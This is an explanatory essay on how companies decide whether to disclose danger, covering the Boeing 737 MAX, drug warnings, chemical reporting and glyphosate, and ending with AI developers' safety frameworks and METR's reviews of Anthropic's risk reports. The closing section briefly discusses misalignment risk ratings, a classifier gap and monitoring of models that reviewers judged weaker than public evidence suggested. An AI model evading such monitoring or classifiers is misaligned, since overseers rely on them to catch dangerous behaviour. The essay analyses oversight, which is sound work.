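Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on two flights, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

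For the 737 MAX, the precaution was flight simulator training for pilots moving from the older 737. Boeing had told airlines that these pilots would not need it. The September 2020 final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described a contract in which Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1m per aircraft if regulators required the training. Southwest first ordered 150 aircraft, so that clause alone could have cost Boeing $150m.

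The committee also found the minutes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. They expected that presenting it as a new function could lead to more certification work and training, and considered treating it as part of an existing system. In 2017 Lion Air, the airline that later had the first crash, asked about simulator training, and Boeing talked the airline out of it.

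In January 2021 the Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the Federal Aviation Administration. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5bn to defer the prosecution. It admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the officials who set training requirements, and that as a result those officials had left MCAS out of their report on pilot training. In 2022 a jury acquitted one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, of fraud. He was the only employee to stand trial over the deception. A judge dismissed the case against Boeing in November 2025 at the government's request.

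Boeing's wish to avoid simulator training is as well documented as any motive in these cases, but Boeing had reason to avoid it even if nobody would have concluded that the aircraft was dangerous. Simulators are expensive and pilots can't fly passengers while they train, so the training would have cost airlines money even if they had complete confidence in the MAX. The choice of words in 2013 comes closer to fear that others would infer danger, but the employees expected regulators to see MCAS as new and in need of extra scrutiny, which is different from thinking it unsafe.

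The Boeing case most resembles Toyota's cancelled pedal redesign, where a precaution would have contradicted what the company had told customers. Protection from lawsuits would not have affected the Southwest discount. In January 2020, with the MAX grounded around the world, Boeing reversed itself and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots. By then the sales promise mattered much less to Boeing than persuading people that the aircraft was safe.

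### How these records came to light

All four sets of records became public because something went badly wrong or somebody sued. TEPCO formed its task force because of the meltdowns, and Congress investigated Boeing because of the crashes. Lawyers in *Cipollone* obtained more than 100,000 internal documents and showed the jury the ones that helped their case. A spokesman for two of the cigarette companies complained that the lawyers had taken snippets out of context. Such records can prove that the motive exists, but they are very little help in judging how common it is.

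Files that come to light only after a disaster cannot show how many companies have dropped a precaution for fear that it would look like an admission of danger. If ten companies' files reveal this, those ten may be the only companies that ever did it, and all of them were unlucky enough to have a disaster. Or a thousand companies may have done it, of which only ten had a disaster.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction. If a company's lawyers warn that a precaution will look like an admission of danger, but managers overrule them and nobody gets hurt, investigators have no reason to ask for the papers. Collections of disasters leave out these cases, and so make the fear seem more influential than it is. On the other hand, companies can conceal the fear when it did stop a precaution. Greer required a lawyer at every XA meeting for this purpose, and it worked for years. The Committee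 on Government Reform and Oversight staff noted that cigarette companies claimed privilege over about 150,000 documents in a lawsuit by the state of Minnesota. Most industries have never had to disclose files of that kind.

A fairer sample would include every company that considered the same safeguard, whether or not an accident came later, and record what each decided. Insurers might be able to assemble one, since they see many companies' safety plans before anyone is hurt. Among existing records, the cigarette papers probably come closest, because litigation opened the files of almost the whole industry. Lawyers in those files raised much the same objection to XA and to Premier, but only XA stayed off the market.

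## Evidence from drug and chemical makers

Drug and chemical makers have to report certain signs of danger to a regulator, even if no disaster or lawsuit exposes their records. Their history can therefore help show whether companies keep quiet about danger even when the law requires them to report it. Drug labels are full of warnings, and fear of lawsuits probably gives drug makers more reason to add a warning than to leave it out. The evidence that companies kept quiet is stronger for chemical makers, which in the United States could long sell most industrial chemicals without testing them first.

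### Adding a warning to a drug label

The US label of a prescription drug is mainly a set of instructions for doctors. The FDA approves the exact wording, and the maker normally needs its permission to change anything. But under the "changes being effected" rule, a maker can apply to add or strengthen a warning and make the change immediately, though the FDA can later reject it. In a brief to the Supreme Court, the Justice Department said the FDA let makers use this rule only for newly discovered risks with enough evidence that the drug caused them.

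The freedom to add a warning also makes it easier to sue a company that didn't. Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a clinic with a migraine in 2000. A physician assistant injected the antinausea drug Phenergan straight into a vein, some of it reached an artery, and Levine lost a forearm to gangrene. The label warned that this could happen, but it did not tell clinicians to use a drip, which removes almost all of the risk. A Vermont jury awarded her $7.4m. The maker, Wyeth, argued that FDA approval of the label barred the suit, but six of the nine Supreme Court justices disagreed in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). At least 20 patients had already had amputations after Phenergan injections, so Wyeth could have analysed those cases and strengthened the warning itself. Only "clear evidence" that the FDA would have refused the change could have protected the company.

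Levine also had evidence that Pfizer had withdrawn another antinausea drug from intravenous use decades earlier because of gangrene. Pfizer's precaution became evidence against another company, as the tugboat radios did in *The T.J. Hooper*.

According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht* (2019), the original 1995 label of Merck's osteoporosis drug Fosamax did not mention an unusual kind of thigh-bone fracture, and in 2008 the company asked the FDA for permission to add the risk. The FDA let Merck list the fractures among the reported side effects but rejected its proposed warning, which described them as stress fractures. In 2010 the agency decided that a warning was needed. More than 500 women sued Merck over the period before that decision. According to the law firm Sills Cummis' note *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht*, Merck conceded that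 it could have tried to change the label sooner but argued that the FDA would have refused.

The Supreme Court sent the case back in 2019 with a stricter test. According to SCOTUSblog's *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht*, the maker must have fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning, and the FDA must have told the maker that it would not approve the warning. In 2024 a federal appeals court found the FDA's letter to Merck too unclear to meet this test and let the claims go ahead.

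A drug maker that suspects a new risk therefore has no entirely safe choice. If it applies for a warning, it creates a dated document showing what it knew, and patients injured before that date may use it to argue that the maker should have acted earlier. If it says nothing, it loses its best defence to a later claim, because under the test in *Albrecht* a maker that hides its evidence from the FDA can't argue that the FDA would have rejected a warning. The test still gives makers a reason to be open with the regulator.

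### Reports that need not be admissions

Drug makers also must tell the FDA when patients come to harm. Under the current regulation, eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, a maker has 15 days to report any event that is both serious and missing from the label. It must report most other events every three months for the first three years after approval and once a year after that. The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval if its maker fails to report.

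The regulation also includes a disclaimer that a report does not necessarily mean the maker has concluded that its drug caused the harm, and that the maker "need not admit, and may deny" that the report is an admission. Law Journal Newsletters (2013) attributes the clause to the FDA's recognition that fear of prosecution or liability would make companies reluctant to report. The FDA's *New Drug and Antibiotic Regulations* (1985) gives a slightly different explanation. The agency had recently added a similar clause to its medical device rule, after comments about product liability, and copied it into the drug rule for consistency. Congress has since put the same protection into a statute, the U.S. Code's *Safety report disclaimers* (2020), which also covers foods, dietary supplements and cosmetics.

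The disclaimer does not stop a jury from seeing a report. The FDA warned that a court might still treat the report as an admission, depending partly on what the maker wrote in it. The breadth of the reporting duty probably protects makers more. They have to report an event "whether or not considered drug related", so a report that a patient had a heart attack reveals almost nothing about what the company thinks caused it. Similarly, when a rule requires a guard on every machine, fitting one reveals little about how dangerous the company thinks that machine is.

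Some of the paperwork does show what the company thinks. If a patient comes to harm in a study of a drug already on sale, the maker has to send a 15-day report only if it concludes that the drug may reasonably have been the cause. Its periodic reports also have to list any action it has taken because of adverse events, such as changing the label or starting a study. It is harder for the maker to deny a danger convincingly after recording such a judgement or precaution.

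Nobody seems to have measured whether the disclaimer led companies to report more. In a 2015 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic found that roughly 10% of about 1.6 million reports of serious and unexpected events had missed the 15-day deadline. Reports were more likely to be late when the patient had died. This could be because companies delay the most damaging news, or because deaths take longer to investigate.

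A duty to report harm doesn't oblige a company to look for it. In 2000 a large trial found several times as many heart attacks among patients taking Merck's painkiller Vioxx as among those taking an older drug. Merck argued that the older drug protected the heart. Its executives considered a trial to find out whether Vioxx was dangerous, and the *New York Times* later published a line from a slide prepared for their meeting: "The implied message is not favorable." Merck did not run a trial devoted to that question. It withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial testing whether the drug prevented bowel polyps showed a higher risk of heart attacks and strokes.

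The slide is unusually direct evidence that Merck worried about what outsiders would infer from a safety trial. But it also lists two other reasons against the trial, that there was no marketing need for one and that the results would come too late to help sales, so Merck might have decided against it even without that worry.

### What warnings do to sales

Some drug warnings have cost far more than the 2% of sales assumed in the worked example. In 2003 and 2004 the FDA warned that antidepressants might increase suicidal thoughts and behaviour in young people. Christine Lu and colleagues (2014) estimated in the *BMJ* that two years later antidepressant use was 31% below the expected level among adolescents, 24% below it among young adults, and 14.5% below it among older adults, whom the warnings did not cover. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which they used as a rough measure of suicide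 attempts, rose by 22% among adolescents, while deaths by suicide did not change. Critics said this was a poor measure of attempts, so it is unclear whether the warnings did harm overall.

In 2005 the FDA issued a narrower warning, that newer antipsychotics increased the risk of death in elderly patients with dementia. Dorsey and colleagues (2010) found that over the next year use fell by 19% among patients with dementia but by only 2% overall. Overall use had been growing by about a third each year, however, so it fell short of what the makers might have expected by more than 2%.

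These are some of the more dramatic cases. In 2012, Dusetzina and colleagues reviewed 49 studies of FDA risk announcements and found that many of the announcements had a delayed effect on prescribing or none. All of these studies examine warnings from the regulator, often with heavy press coverage. A maker that quietly adds a sentence to its label would presumably lose fewer sales.

Higher liability may not make drug makers more cautious. In *Unintended Consequences of Products Liability*, Helland, Lakdawalla, Malani and Seabury compared states with different liability rules and found that doctors prescribed more where drug makers faced greater liability. They argue that a national manufacturer barely responds to one state's law, while local doctors become less careful because the manufacturer bears more of the blame. If they are right, a single state can do little to improve a national label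 by making it easier to sue over a missing warning.

### Too many warnings or too few?

In 2011 Duke, Friedlin and Ryan counted the side effects on more than 5,600 US drug labels. The average label listed 70, and one listed 525. This looks more like over-warning than silence. Adding nausea to a list of 69 side effects barely reduces sales, and it gives the company a defense if a patient with nausea sues.

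Too many warnings can hurt patients, because doctors may miss the important risk in a long list or stop prescribing a drug that would have helped. Justice Breyer agreed with the result in *Wyeth* but noted that lawsuits could sometimes interfere with the FDA's effort to put a specific set of cautions on a label. He suggested that the agency could issue rules on when its required warnings are a maximum as well as a minimum.

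Fear of lawsuits can even make a company so cautious that it withdraws a safe product. Merrell Dow stopped selling the morning-sickness drug Bendectin in 1983, when it faced many lawsuits claiming that the drug caused birth defects. Good studies did not find that it did, and in 2013 the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients under another name.

But a label can have too many warnings and still lack an important one. Phenergan's label described gangrene and amputation at length but didn't tell clinicians to avoid the more dangerous way of giving the drug. Drug makers have much less reason to resist adding a side effect to a list than to resist an instruction that would stop doctors from using the drug in a common way. Counting listed side effects therefore can't show whether liability leads companies to include too few of the warnings that would reduce sales the most.

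### The request to remove thimerosal from vaccines

In 1999 American health authorities took a visible precaution that many people saw as proof of harm. Thimerosal is a preservative that contains mercury and stops bacteria from growing in vaccine vials. When the FDA added up the doses in the childhood vaccine schedule, it found that some babies could receive 187.5 micrograms of mercury by six months. This exceeded one federal guideline for methylmercury, though thimerosal releases a different mercury compound.

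On 7 July the American Academy of Pediatrics and the US Public Health Service asked manufacturers to remove thimerosal as soon as possible. They said there was no evidence of harm and that going unvaccinated was much more dangerous. The academy said the change would "make safe vaccines even safer".

They also advised doctors to delay the first hepatitis B dose, usually given at birth, for babies whose mothers did not carry the virus. The vaccine researcher Paul Offit wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2007 that about 10% of hospitals went much further and stopped giving the vaccine to any newborns, including those at high risk. A three-month-old in Michigan, whose mother was infected, died of hepatitis B. A vaccine without thimerosal was available by September 1999, but some hospitals were slow to start vaccinating at birth again.

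Later studies found little evidence that thimerosal was harmful. Hviid and colleagues (2003) followed more than 467,000 Danish children and found that autism was no more common among those who had received thimerosal than among those who had not. In 2004 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, concluded that the evidence favoured rejecting a link. Thompson and colleagues (2007) tested 1,047 children on 42 measures of brain function and found only a few small associations with exposure. In some of these, the children with more exposure did better.

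Many parents still asked why anyone would remove thimerosal from vaccines if it was harmless. About 5,000 families filed autism claims in the federal vaccine court, which rejected the test cases on thimerosal in 2010. In July 2025 the US health department, led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of thimerosal, adopted advice to stop using the few flu vaccines that still contained it.

It is hard to say how much of this the 1999 request caused. In 1998 a British paper had already linked autism to a vaccine without thimerosal, and the word "mercury" would have frightened many parents anyway. The loss of trust might have been worse if the authorities had said nothing and the FDA's figures had then leaked. The missed hepatitis B doses are easier to trace to the request, but hospitals may have misunderstood rushed and complicated advice rather than concluded that the vaccine was dangerous.

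### The duty to report chemical risks

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 applies to companies that make, process or distribute chemicals. A company must immediately tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical poses a substantial risk to health or the environment, unless it knows that the agency has already been adequately informed. The EPA currently gives companies 30 days to report.

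A drug maker has to report almost everything it hears, while a chemical maker first has to decide that its information is serious enough. A chemical maker's report therefore reveals more, because it suggests that somebody at the company thought the chemical might be dangerous.

In 1991 the EPA offered an amnesty to companies that had failed to report. A company that joined had to search its files and hand over what it found, paying $15,000 for each overdue study of effects on people and $6,000 for each other overdue study. No company had to pay more than $1m. The ordinary maximum penalty was $25,000 a day, so withholding an animal study for a year could in theory have cost a company about $9m. Under the cap, a company with 167 overdue animal studies could hand over any number of others at no extra cost.

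More than 100 companies joined the amnesty and submitted more than 10,000 studies and reports. These submissions show that a legal duty had not been enough to make companies report. But the total probably overstates how much they had deliberately hidden, because companies had disagreed with the EPA about what counted as a substantial risk, and the amnesty gave them reason to submit doubtful cases too. The amnesty did not protect them from private lawsuits, which suggests that fear of being sued was not an overwhelming obstacle for those that joined, though nobody knows what the other companies withheld.

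DuPont's handling of PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon, is the best-known case under section 8(e). In 1981 its supplier, 3M, told DuPont that PFOA seemed to cause eye defects in unborn rats. DuPont moved women out of the parts of its West Virginia plant where they might be exposed. It also tested blood from pregnant workers and their babies, and learned that the chemical could pass from mother to child. It did not report this to the EPA. Later it found PFOA in public drinking water near the plant and did not report that either.

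The EPA took action against DuPont in 2004. In December 2005 the company agreed to pay a $10.25m penalty and spend another $6.25m on environmental projects, without admitting that it broke the law. The EPA called this the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained.

DuPont had therefore taken a precaution that its workers could see while telling the regulator nothing. This is consistent with a fear that officials would infer danger, but the company's records suggest more strongly that it kept releasing PFOA because of cost. At a meeting in 1984, managers discussed ways to cut emissions and found none economically attractive. They also noted that DuPont was already liable for 32 years of past operations. Unlike Greer at Liggett, who had feared that a precaution would increase liability for the past, DuPont's managers thought that stopping would do little to reduce it. In *Is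 Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (2017), Shapira and Zingales used these records to argue that polluting was a rational choice for the company because it was unlikely to be caught.

### Why a chemical maker may prefer not to test

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that liability law gives companies a reason not to test their products. Someone who sues over a cancer has to prove that the company's chemical can cause that kind of cancer. If nobody has studied whether it can, the claim will usually fail, however careless the company was. A company that tests its own chemical may produce the evidence the claim would otherwise lack.

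Suppose there is a 10% chance that a chemical is dangerous. If a test proves that it is, the company will owe $100m for past exposure. Without the test, victims of a dangerous chemical have a 5% chance of proving their case. The company's expected liability is then $10m if it tests and $0.5m if it doesn't, so it would refuse even a free test. (This ignores any harm the company could prevent by acting on the result.) In Shavell's model, strict liability leads companies to investigate, but that result depends on victims being able to show what injured them.

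Wagner proposed that courts presume a chemical caused the harm if its maker had not done basic testing, and let the maker try to prove otherwise. Staying ignorant would then be riskier for a company.

The lack of public toxicity data was consistent with the argument. In 1998 the EPA reviewed about 3,000 chemicals that companies made or imported in quantities above a million pounds a year. It found no publicly available results from basic toxicity tests for 43% of them, and a complete set for only 7%. A full set of tests cost about $205,000, which is small for a major product but a fifth of annual sales for a chemical that sells a million pounds a year at a dollar a pound. Cost may therefore explain some of the gaps. Companies may also have had results that they did not publish.

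The law gives manufacturers some reason to test their chemicals, because it expects them to know what an expert in their field would know, which can include a duty to test. But this reason is weakened because a victim still has to prove that the chemical caused the illness. A stronger reason is that a company can't stop others from testing. If university scientists find a danger, a maker without its own studies has little evidence to answer them with. This may be a strong reason to test a widely used chemical, but most chemicals attract little outside attention.

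The legal scholar David Bernstein criticised a related proposal by Margaret Berger and Aaron Twerski, which would have let patients sue over a missing warning without proving that the drug had injured them. He thought it would create large liabilities for makers of harmless products and lead to more unnecessary warnings. His worry is reasonable given what happened with Bendectin. It applies less to Wagner's presumption because a maker could avoid the presumption by testing, but juries would still have to judge whether it had tested enough.

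### Glyphosate and the approved label

John Durnell used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25m because the label had no cancer warning. Thousands of others have sued over the product, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability* (2026). In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer research agency classified glyphosate, the main ingredient, as probably carcinogenic, but the EPA and regulators in several other countries have concluded otherwise.

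In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned the award by seven votes to two in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*. Federal law bars states from imposing pesticide labelling requirements that differ from the federal ones. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that the EPA had approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning and that Monsanto had to use that label until the agency approved or required another. A state jury therefore could not penalise the company for leaving the warning out.

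Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, replied that EPA approval did not prove that a label was adequate. The agency had once fined Monsanto because a Roundup container could leak onto the user, although it had approved the label without a warning about leaks. At least six times, it had also let manufacturers add cancer warnings for particular states without prior approval, and one of those manufacturers belonged to Bayer, Monsanto's owner. Jackson argued that lawsuits have an "information-forcing effect" because they encourage makers to track injuries. Kavanaugh answered that makers already have to send the EPA new information about harmful effects or face civil and criminal penalties.

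In 2021 Bayer announced that it would replace the glyphosate in the Roundup it sold to American households. It said it was doing so only to manage the risk of lawsuits, not because of any safety concern. The Supreme Court noted that the change has since taken place. Bayer went ahead during the litigation even though plaintiffs could have called the change an admission. It apparently cared more about preventing future claims than about how the change would look in existing ones, which fits Justice Mosk's reasoning in *Ault*.

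The ruling does not end all lawsuits over pesticides. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell expects that people may still be able to sue over defective design, negligent testing, fraud or breach of warranty. If courts accept claims for negligent testing, pesticide makers will still have some of the incentive to investigate that Wagner wanted to create.

### What duties to test and report can change

American law now treats a missing warning quite differently for different products. The table simplifies the rules.

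| Product | Must the maker test before selling? | Can it add a serious warning without approval? | Can users sue over a missing warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand-name drug | Yes | Yes, if it has new safety information | Usually |
| Generic drug | Mainly to show that it matches the original | No | Usually not |
| Pesticide | Yes | No, according to *Durnell* | Not if the EPA approved the label without it |
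| Industrial chemical | Usually only if the EPA requires it | Generally yes | Yes, but they need evidence that it caused the harm |

Mandatory testing weakens the incentive to stay silent more than mandatory reporting does. Section 8(e) requires a company to report any danger it finds, and in Polinsky and Shavell's model this gives the company less reason to test for dangers. A drug maker has to test its product before selling it, because the FDA won't approve a drug without trials. Since every drug needs trials, running one doesn't suggest that the maker is worried.

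That protection weakens once the drug is on sale and further research becomes partly voluntary. Vioxx had passed its required trials, and the study that Merck's executives discussed in 2000 would have stood out because nobody had ordered it. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to require safety studies of drugs already on the market, which should make such a study look less like an admission of danger. But the FDA must suspect a problem before it can order a study, and the company usually knows more about its drug than the agency does.

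The European Union has required chemical makers to submit safety data since 2007, under the slogan "no data, no market". This removes much of the reward for ignorance that Wagner described. But a German government review in 2018 found that about a third of the files it checked on the highest-volume chemicals did not meet the requirements.

Reporting duties also depend on somebody noticing when a company breaks them. The EPA learned of DuPont's failure to report from Robert Bilott, a lawyer for a West Virginia farmer whose cattle were dying, rather than from its own inspections. Bilott obtained the company's records in a lawsuit and wrote to the agency in 2001. Pesticide makers still have to report harmful effects after *Durnell*, but plaintiffs' lawyers now have less reason to search company files for effects that went unreported.

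## What AI developers disclose about danger, and what they hold back

AI developers mostly decide for themselves when to call a model dangerous. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its rules for deciding this, and the person who led the rewrite said the old rules had put staff under pressure to conclude that models had not crossed its capability thresholds. That account is the most direct evidence so far that an AI developer has had a reason to avoid declaring a danger. But the pressure came mainly from the burden of the safeguards that a declaration would have triggered. Developers have also declared thresholds crossed more often than we would expect if they simply feared admitting danger.

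### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

The original *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023 tied each capability threshold to a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic was supposed to pause. Anthropic defined the second and third levels and left the higher ones mostly blank. People generally took the higher levels to require, among other things, stopping government-backed hackers from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. When Anthropic (2026) announced the new policy, it noted that the research organisation RAND considers its own strictest security standard "currently not possible".

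Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, described the effect in a post on the day of the announcement. Staff knew that declaring that a system had crossed one of the higher thresholds could be "extremely damaging to the company", because the policy would then require a pause or slowdown that competitors did not have to match. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. He did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements.

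Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, so he had a reason to stress the old policy's faults. But he was also admitting something awkward about his own employer, and unlike TEPCO, he wasn't explaining a disaster.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite in its announcement. The first was uncertainty: "We found pre-set capability levels to be far more ambiguous than we anticipated." The others were a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of meeting the higher requirements on its own. The pressure that Karnofsky described was not among them. Anthropic came closest to that subject when it said that it could have defined the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

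Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, count the perverse incentive among the justifications for the change and warn that the incentive could have led to a misleading picture of the risk. They also note that an escape clause in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. Using the clause would also have tempted Anthropic to argue that its model added little to the existing danger.

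### Fear of the safeguards and fear of the admission

Karnofsky attributed the expected damage entirely to the pause. A company would dread a long pause even if it made no customer, court or official think worse of its model. His account therefore supports fear of the pause itself as a motive much more than fear of seeming to admit danger.

Liggett's lawyers had feared that people would believe what the XA cigarette implied about older cigarettes. Anthropic had, in one respect, the opposite worry, that outsiders would not believe the danger from AI was real. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies, but found that its own uncertainty made "a weak external case" for joint action. Karnofsky expected that a pause by one company would "mostly be seen as crying wolf".

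The rewrite offers a rough way to separate the two motives, because it lowered the cost of declaring a threshold crossed while leaving the declaration's meaning to outsiders much the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that a declaration would cost a developer $1bn in delayed releases and $50m in customers frightened away. If the developer drops the pause, its reason to stay silent shrinks from $1.05bn to $50m. Anthropic's cost fell steeply, because under the new policy a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research obliges the company only to pursue the relevant goals in its own safety roadmap, goals it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. If the cost of delay was the main obstacle, Anthropic should have become more willing to declare that threshold crossed after February 2026.

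Critics objected that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause without removing the temptation to deny that a model was dangerous. They argued that if staff felt that pressure, the company could have kept the commitment and let someone else decide when it applied. Some also recalled employees describing the pause as binding, and Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. But he argued that no leading developer would stop for long on its own, and that staff would find it easier to be honest about risk once honesty no longer had such extreme consequences.

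Williams and Freund first reacted negatively but mostly came to agree with this view. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and thought it better for the company to admit this than to keep a promise it would not honour. But they also thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and they did not expect a written report of high risk to cause the same reaction.

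They were also concerned that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The policy requires an outside review only when a model is extremely capable and the company has significantly redacted its report. The objection is therefore at least partly right. A company is less tempted to avoid admitting danger when the admission has milder consequences, but the people making the judgement still work for the company, and any gain in candour required Anthropic to give up what would have been its most drastic precaution.

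### Thresholds that developers have declared

The best evidence that AI developers don't generally fear declaring danger comes from Anthropic's third safety level, where the safeguards were affordable. In May 2025 Anthropic activated them for its new model, Claude Opus 4, without having shown that the model needed them. They included stronger security and separate filters, called classifiers, that scan users' requests and the model's answers for help with making weapons.

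The concern was mainly chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's models were passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too crude to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time it ended. Nine months after the company activated the safeguards, Karnofsky wrote that it still lacked compelling evidence of high risk.

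Publishing the precaution seems to have made it harder to weaken. Anthropic issued a report explaining why it thought the safeguards met its standard. Karnofsky recalled that when colleagues later proposed loosening a filter or exempting a customer, people often pointed out that the company would "have to explain why" in the next update.

OpenAI has made similar declarations. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its safety framework. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as its first with "High" capability in cybersecurity. In both cases it said it had no definitive proof and was acting as a precaution. Later in 2026 it declared that Astra had reached the next level, the "critical" threshold, in cybersecurity.

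Calling a declaration precautionary lets a developer add a safeguard without conceding that the danger is real, much as drug makers can report a side effect without admitting that the drug caused it. But in the experiments on mobile phones, explaining that a precaution dealt only with a possible danger made people more worried. A plaintiff could also argue that a developer unable to rule out a danger knew enough to investigate further.

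These declarations show that Anthropic and OpenAI will let people infer some danger, at least when the companies can afford the safeguards. Anthropic described the cost of its third-level safeguards as reasonable. The declarations are much weaker evidence of what either company would do if it had to stop selling a model.

Other large developers make it harder to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. The table compares some of their releases from 2025, before new laws required more reporting.

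| Developer and model | What the developer declared | When it published its first safety findings |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | It could not rule out the need for stronger safeguards | At release |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | "High" capability in biology and chemistry, as a precaution | At release |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | An early alert level in cybersecurity, below the actual threshold | About three weeks after the public could first use it |
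| Meta, Llama 4 | No threshold crossed | At release, in brief |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Test results, with no dangerous level declared | About six weeks after release |

The alert level lets Google DeepMind issue a warning before it officially considers a model dangerous. It means a successor might reach the threshold within months, and the company said it had sped up its work on safeguards in response. This probably makes a declaration less alarming, but it also lets the company give an intermediate answer in unclear cases where Anthropic or OpenAI might have treated the threshold as crossed.

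Meta's 2025 framework gave the company little occasion to declare a model dangerous. Meta committed not to release a model it judged high-risk until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate, so any model it released was, by its own account, not high-risk. Outsiders would learn of a dangerous model only if Meta chose to announce one it was holding back.

xAI's 2025 framework relied heavily on how a model behaves with its safeguards switched on. One of its standards was that a model should answer fewer than one in 20 requests for restricted information. A company can meet such a standard without saying how dangerous the model would be if the safeguards failed, although xAI did also publish tests of Grok 4's knowledge of biology. The six-week delay drew criticism from researchers at competing developers. Disbelief in the general danger is an unlikely explanation, because Elon Musk, who founded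 xAI, has often warned that AI could destroy humanity. Haste and a small safety staff could explain it without any fear of an admission.

AI companies' disclosures seem to differ less in private. In February and March 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, ran a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies that build them. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. These companies tell the public quite different amounts but were willing to show an evaluator much the same things, so some of their public reticence may depend on who is reading.

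A developer can also move a threshold to avoid declaring that a model has crossed it. Anthropic's old policy had a threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 of the policy replaced this threshold and a higher one with a single threshold, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had previously defined the higher threshold this way. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists further changes to the thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

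Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews AI developers' safety documents in detail, predicts in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. He also expects developers to treat an obviously risky model as if it had crossed a threshold, even if it technically falls short. If he is right, the number of thresholds that developers say their models have crossed is a poor guide to how dangerous the models are, and could overstate or understate the danger.

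### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

The new policy also introduced Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the overall danger from its models every three to six months. The policy lets Anthropic redact the reports for reasons such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety. METR has reviewed parts of the first two reports and saw some of what Anthropic withheld, so its reviews offer a rare chance to compare what an AI developer published with what it knew.

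METR (2026) thought that the first report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from models automating research. One problem was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had emerged since the model's release. Miscounting the answer made the model look safer, but this seems better explained by carelessness than concealment, since it would be odd to falsify a single survey answer.

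METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) adds that the report "relies substantially on non-public evidence", including internal tests and monitoring. Readers therefore had to take much of the argument on trust, even though Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions.

In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report's cybersecurity implications. Anthropic also disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had failed to notice for eleven months, and it raised its risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons because of the gap. This disclosure is hard to reconcile with a strong fear of admissions, since a plaintiff injured during those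 months would want to know about the gap.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, covers part of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. The reviewers had read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of the report, and these led them to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

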